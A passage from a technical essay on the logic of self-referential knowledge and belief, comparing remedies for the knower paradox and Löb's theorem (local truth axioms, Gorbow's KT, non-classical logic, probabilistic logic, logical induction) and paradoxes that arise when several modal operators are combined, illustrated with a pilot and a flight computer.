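2. Every sentence of A is something the agent knows, because it follows from A.
3. ¬κ does not follow from A. An agent that knows every sentence satisfies A if κ is true, so A is compatible with κ.
4. K ¬κ is therefore false in the model. Since κ is false too, the biconditional is true.
5. All of A is true in the model, so whatever follows from A is true there. This makes the truth axiom true.

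The same method works for ψ ↔ ¬K ψ. The full theory then proves both ψ and that the agent does not know ψ. There is no contradiction, because the proof of ψ uses the truth axiom, and necessitation no longer applies to proofs that use it.

The agent can also have positive introspection, but not negative introspection. If ¬K φ → K ¬K φ were true for every φ, the agent would know K φ → φ for every φ, which the remedy has to avoid. The proof is the same proof by cases used for belief in KD45.

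Positive introspection causes a further problem. Suppose the agent has a Löb sentence for s, where s means that some input is safe, and knows that it does not know s. It then knows K s → s, because it knows that the "if" part is false. By Löb's theorem, it knows s. But by the truth axiom, it does not know s. So the agent can never know that it does not know s, and a cockpit monitor could never make a pilot who reasons this way aware that he does not know the input is safe. Without positive introspection, Löb's theorem no longer follows, and such awareness is possible again. This is a practical reason to give up positive introspection along with knowledge of the truth axiom.

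The method also works for a knowledge predicate. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* proves that all the principles of S4 are consistent with Peano arithmetic if the truth axiom is local. Its model uses the ordinary natural numbers, and the agent again knows whatever follows from the global axioms.

Making the truth axiom local does not resolve every paradox. Suppose the students in the surprise test know that there will be a test on one of several days, that they will notice each day without a test, and that they will not know the day in advance. They can then exclude the days one by one, starting with the last, until they know that the test is on the first day, which contradicts the surprise. This argument does not use the truth axiom. If there are at least two possible days, we can restore consistency by making the surprise local, so that the students will not know the day in advance, but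 they do not know this about themselves.

### A truth predicate beside the knowledge predicate

In a language with predicates, we can replace the truth axiom K φ → φ with K(φ) → T(φ), which means that whatever the agent knows is true. Gorbow's system KT uses this version and keeps necessitation for knowledge. Its truth predicate T comes from the theory of truth that Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard published in 1987.

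In their theory, truth commutes with the logical words. For example, ¬φ is true exactly when φ is not true. Two rules also let us infer that φ is true from a proof of φ, and infer φ from a proof that φ is true. But the theory does not have T(φ) ↔ φ as an axiom for every φ, because the instance for the liar sentence would make the theory inconsistent.

This blocks Montague's argument near the start. Let ψ be "the agent does not know ψ". If the agent knows ψ, then ψ is true, written T(ψ). The next step needs T(ψ) → ψ, which KT does not provide for this sentence.

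Gorbow (2025), in *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge*, proves that KT is consistent with a method called revision semantics. We start with a guess about which sentences are true at each world. T applies to the sentences that the guess counts as true at that world, and K to those that it counts as true at every accessible world. We then evaluate all sentences again, use the results as the next guess, and repeat. In a model with one world and an arrow from it to itself, this happens to ψ:

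| Round | ψ according to the guess | K(ψ) | T(ψ) | ψ when evaluated again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | false | true |
| 2 | true | true | true | false |
| 3 | false | false | false | true |

The value of ψ never settles, but K(ψ) → T(ψ) is true in every round. The formula K(ψ) → ψ is false in round 2, because the agent "knows" ψ according to the guess while ψ is false when evaluated. If each world has an arrow to itself, every finite set of KT's axioms holds from some round onwards. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so no such proof exists.

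In KT the agent can express "everything I know is true" as a single sentence, and knows it. For a plain sentence s about the aircraft, KT also proves T(s) ↔ s, so the agent knows K(s) → s without having to know s. By Löb's theorem it would also know s, but the theorem requires positive introspection, which is inconsistent with KT. To show the inconsistency, suppose the agent knows ψ, the sentence "the agent does not know ψ". With positive introspection it knows that it knows ψ, and by the meaning of ψ it also knows that it does not. It would then know a contradiction, which would have to be true because everything it knows is true. So the agent does not know ψ. This proves ψ, and by necessitation the agent knows ψ, which is a contradiction.

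Gorbow replaces positive introspection with the weaker principle that if the agent knows that a sentence *is true*, then it knows that it knows the sentence. This principle is consistent with KT and yields ordinary positive introspection for a large class of sentences.

KT therefore lets an agent trust its knowledge about safety without concluding that everything is safe. But this does not help the flight computer that has to approve a successor, because KT can't prove that the agent knows every theorem of KT. If it could, it would prove that its own theorems are true, and so that it is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The agent therefore has no general guarantee about proofs in KT that a successor might find later.

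Gorbow also uses Löb's theorem as a tool, as Bárász and colleagues do. Common knowledge among a group can be defined by a sentence that refers to itself, and Gorbow uses the theorem to show that any two formulas that fit this definition are provably equivalent. In the part of KT that concerns only belief, one can prove that *if* the theory proves two such formulas equivalent, then they are equivalent. By Löb's theorem, the theory therefore proves that they are equivalent.

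### Giving up classical logic

In *Non-Classical Knowledge*, Jerzak (2017) keeps the truth axiom, the agent's knowledge of it, and the principle that an agent can extend its knowledge by reasoning. He blames classical logic for the paradox. In his theory, based on work by Saul Kripke and Hartry Field, a sentence can have the value 1, 0 or ½. If a sentence has value *v*, its negation has value 1 − *v*. An argument is valid if its conclusion has value 1 whenever all its premises do.

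Proof by contradiction is not valid in Jerzak's logic. In the knower paradox, we suppose that the agent knows the sentence, derive that it does not, and then conclude, without the supposition, that it does not. In Jerzak's logic, the derivation shows only that "the agent knows the sentence" does not have the value 1. It may have the value ½, in which case its negation also has the value ½.

This makes other reasoning harder. With the ordinary conditional, even "if φ, then φ" has the value ½ when φ does, so Jerzak adds a second conditional developed by Field. Sentences about the aircraft still have the value 1 or 0, so we can reason about them classically, and the accident derivations still work as long as the sentences about the pilot's knowledge and belief also have these values. But nobody can assert that the agent does not know the paradoxical sentence, although this seems to be the lesson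 of the paradox. Jerzak thinks his approach suits knowledge as we ordinarily talk about it, but is less sure about mathematical knowledge.

### Consistent belief without introspection

One repair for LSED was to remove Reasonable Belief and keep only belief consistency, axiom K and necessitation for belief. These three principles are consistent even in a language with arithmetic, because they hold in Friedman and Sheard's theory of truth if we read "φ is true" as "the agent believes φ". The theory's truth predicate never applies to both φ and ¬φ (belief consistency), distributes over implication (axiom K), and applies to every theorem (necessitation).

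Such an agent can know that its beliefs are consistent, which a modest reasoner can't.

The drawback for the agent in Friedman and Sheard's theory is McGee's ω-inconsistency, which arises because the theory includes his quantifier axiom. KT contains the theory, so it is ω-inconsistent too. The revision method shows why this need not lead to a contradiction. Each finite part of the theory is true of the ordinary numbers after enough rounds of revision, although the whole theory is never true at once.

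If we give up the quantifier axiom, we can interpret the other axioms in the ordinary natural numbers. We run the revision through all its finite rounds and let the agent believe exactly those sentences that stay true from some round onwards. The agent never believes both φ and ¬φ, its beliefs are closed under modus ponens, and it believes every theorem. The truth value of "I do not believe this sentence" keeps changing, so the agent believes neither the sentence nor its negation, and the sentence is therefore true.

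This interpretation doesn't come from a possible-worlds model. The simplest frames that can support a self-referential predicate, in the sense of Halbach, Leitgeb and Welch, have no infinite path of arrows. The chain used for FairBot is an example. In such a frame, we can fix the agent's beliefs first at the dead ends, where it believes everything, then at the worlds that lead only to dead ends, and so on upwards.

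If an agent's beliefs are consistent at every world, the frame must be serial, meaning that every world has access to at least one world. The predicate can't be interpreted on a serial frame if every world has only the ordinary numbers, so such an agent needs a different kind of model. A modest reasoner does not.

### Probabilities in place of beliefs

An agent that assigns probabilities to sentences does not have to decide whether it believes "I do not believe this sentence". Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, add a symbol P for the agent's own probabilities to the language. They prove that the agent can satisfy the following principle for all sentences φ and rational numbers a and b:

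*If a < P(φ) < b, then the agent is certain that a < P(φ) < b.*

Let ψ be the sentence "P(ψ) < 0.5". If P(ψ) were below 0.5, the agent would be certain of this, and so certain of ψ, which would make P(ψ) equal to 1. If P(ψ) were above 0.5, the agent would be certain of this, and so certain that ψ is false, which would make P(ψ) equal to 0. So P(ψ) is 0.5. The principle causes no contradiction because it applies only to open intervals. The agent is certain that P(ψ) lies within any given positive distance of 0.5, but not that it equals 0.5.

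The agent is mistaken about this. It gives probability 0.5 to ψ, the sentence "P(ψ) is below 0.5". It is also certain, for each number n, that P(ψ) is less than 1/n away from 0.5. ψ and all of these certainties could be true together only if P(ψ) were below 0.5 by an amount smaller than every 1/n. This is a probabilistic form of McGee's defect, in which the agent is certain of every instance of a generalization but not of the generalization itself.

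*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day. Its defining property is that if these probabilities are treated as market prices, no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm's probabilities for sentences like "today's probability of this sentence is below 0.5" approach 0.5. Its probability that arithmetic has no short proof of a contradiction approaches 1, where "short" can mean any computable length that grows with the number of days. Its probability for the full consistency of arithmetic, however, does not approach 0 or 1.

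The algorithm also learns to trust its future self. Roughly, its probability of φ, given that its later probability of φ is above 0.99, is at least about 0.99. Löb's theorem would turn this kind of trust into certainty, but here the trust has only a mild effect. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it will later give "this input is safe" a probability above 0.99. Its present probability that the input is safe must then be at least about 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.297. At that probability, a rule that permits an action only when the probability of safety is above 0.99 would still exclude the input.

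These guarantees hold only in the long run, so we can't infer from them how accurate the algorithm is on any particular day. They therefore can't replace a proof when an agent has to make a single irreversible decision.

### Operators that fail together

Each remedy so far has dealt with only one operator. But a logic of knowledge, belief, action and safe action has four kinds of operator, and some contradictions appear only when we combine them.

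An old remedy, modelled on Alfred Tarski's hierarchy of languages, restricts the truth axiom and necessitation to sentences that don't use the knowledge predicate. Laan (2025), in *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics*, shows how this can go wrong with two predicates. Suppose one is for the pilot's knowledge and one for the computer's, and we apply the restriction to each separately. Each is consistent by itself. Now let λ be "The pilot does not know that the computer knows this sentence":

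1. If the pilot knows that the computer knows λ, then the computer knows λ, by the truth axiom for the pilot.
2. If the computer knows λ, then λ is true, by the truth axiom for the computer.
3. So if the pilot knows that the computer knows λ, then the pilot does not know this. The pilot therefore does not know it, and λ is true.
4. We have proved λ, so the computer knows it, and the pilot knows that the computer knows it. This contradicts line 3.

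The restriction doesn't stop this because λ only *mentions* the computer's knowledge, inside the name of another sentence. We can repair the restriction by limiting both sets of principles to sentences that use neither predicate. But then the truth axiom no longer covers knowledge about knowledge, and Gorbow objects that such restrictions are hard to justify and make common knowledge hard to reason about.

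Assumptions about belief and action together can also lead to a contradiction. Let c be an instrument check. Belief and [c] can each have axiom K, necessitation and consistency without contradiction, and we can even interpret both as Friedman and Sheard's truth predicate. But suppose also that whatever the pilot will believe after the check is true, i.e. [c]B φ → φ for every φ. Let λ be "After the check I will not believe this sentence". Then [c]B λ → λ gives ¬[c]B λ, and so λ. Applying necessitation for belief and then for [c] gives [c]B λ, a contradiction. So no action in such a logic can be a reliable way of forming beliefs about *all* sentences, though the check may still be reliable about the instruments.

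The proof is Montague's argument with the pair [c]B in place of K. Laan proves that the same happens for any finite string of operators if the string obeys the truth axiom and each operator in it obeys necessitation. A bimodal version of the believer paradox shows that consistency and positive introspection for a pair can also lead to inconsistency. Four operators already give sixteen ordered pairs to check, counting pairs of the same operator.

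The usual link between knowledge and belief can cause trouble in a similar way. Suppose knowledge has positive introspection and belief has none. Both remedies discussed above allow this, the first with a local truth axiom. Now add K φ → B φ and let the agent know all the axioms except the truth axiom:

1. ¬B ⊥. This is belief consistency.
2. ¬K ⊥. From line 1, because whatever the agent knows it believes.
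3. K(K ⊥ → ⊥). Necessitation on line 2, written as an implication.
4. K ⊥. Löb's theorem for knowledge, which contradicts line 2.

The agent can't at once know that its beliefs are consistent, know that knowledge implies belief, and have positive introspection for knowledge. Giving up positive introspection is enough to restore consistency. To see this, let the agent know and believe exactly what follows from the axioms other than the truth axiom. The revision method shows that these axioms are consistent, even with Löb sentences for both operators. All the axioms, including the truth axiom, are then true of the agent. This agent knows that its beliefs are consistent, but it doesn't know that its knowledge is true.

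In their 2001 paper "No Future", Leon Horsten and Hannes Leitgeb found a paradox that involves two temporal predicates. A simple version uses "it will always be the case that" and "it has always been the case that". If φ has always been the case at some future time, then φ is the case now. Suppose time has no end, so whatever will always be the case will be the case at some time. Then "it will always be the case that it has always been the case that φ" implies φ, and with necessitation for both predicates, this pair leads to the same contradiction as [c]B. To avoid the contradiction while keeping the other principles, we must accept that time ends.

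Stern and Fischer (2015), in *Paradoxes of Interaction?*, ask whether such results are new or are disguised versions of paradoxes about a single operator. They define reduction precisely and find examples of both kinds. The No Future paradox is irreducible by their definition. A designer who checks each operator separately can therefore miss a paradox, even with a complete list of the paradoxes that affect single operators.

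The table compares the remedies when applied to a single operator. "Ordinary numbers" means the theory can be true of the natural numbers without extra elements, and a dash means the principle plays no part in the remedy.

| Remedy | Truth axiom | Agent can vouch for its own reliability | Consistency | Positive introspection | Ordinary numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GL | no | only about what it already believes | not guaranteed | yes | yes |
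| Local truth axiom | yes | no | yes, but the agent can't know it if it has positive introspection | optional | yes |
| Truth predicate (KT) | yes, as K(φ) → T(φ) | yes | yes | for what the agent knows to be true | no |
| Non-classical logic | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Belief without introspection | no | only that its beliefs are consistent | yes | no | yes, without the quantifier axiom |
| Probabilities (Christiano and colleagues) | no | – | yes | almost exact | no |
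| Logical induction | no | approximately, in the long run | in the limit | approximately, in the long run | yes |
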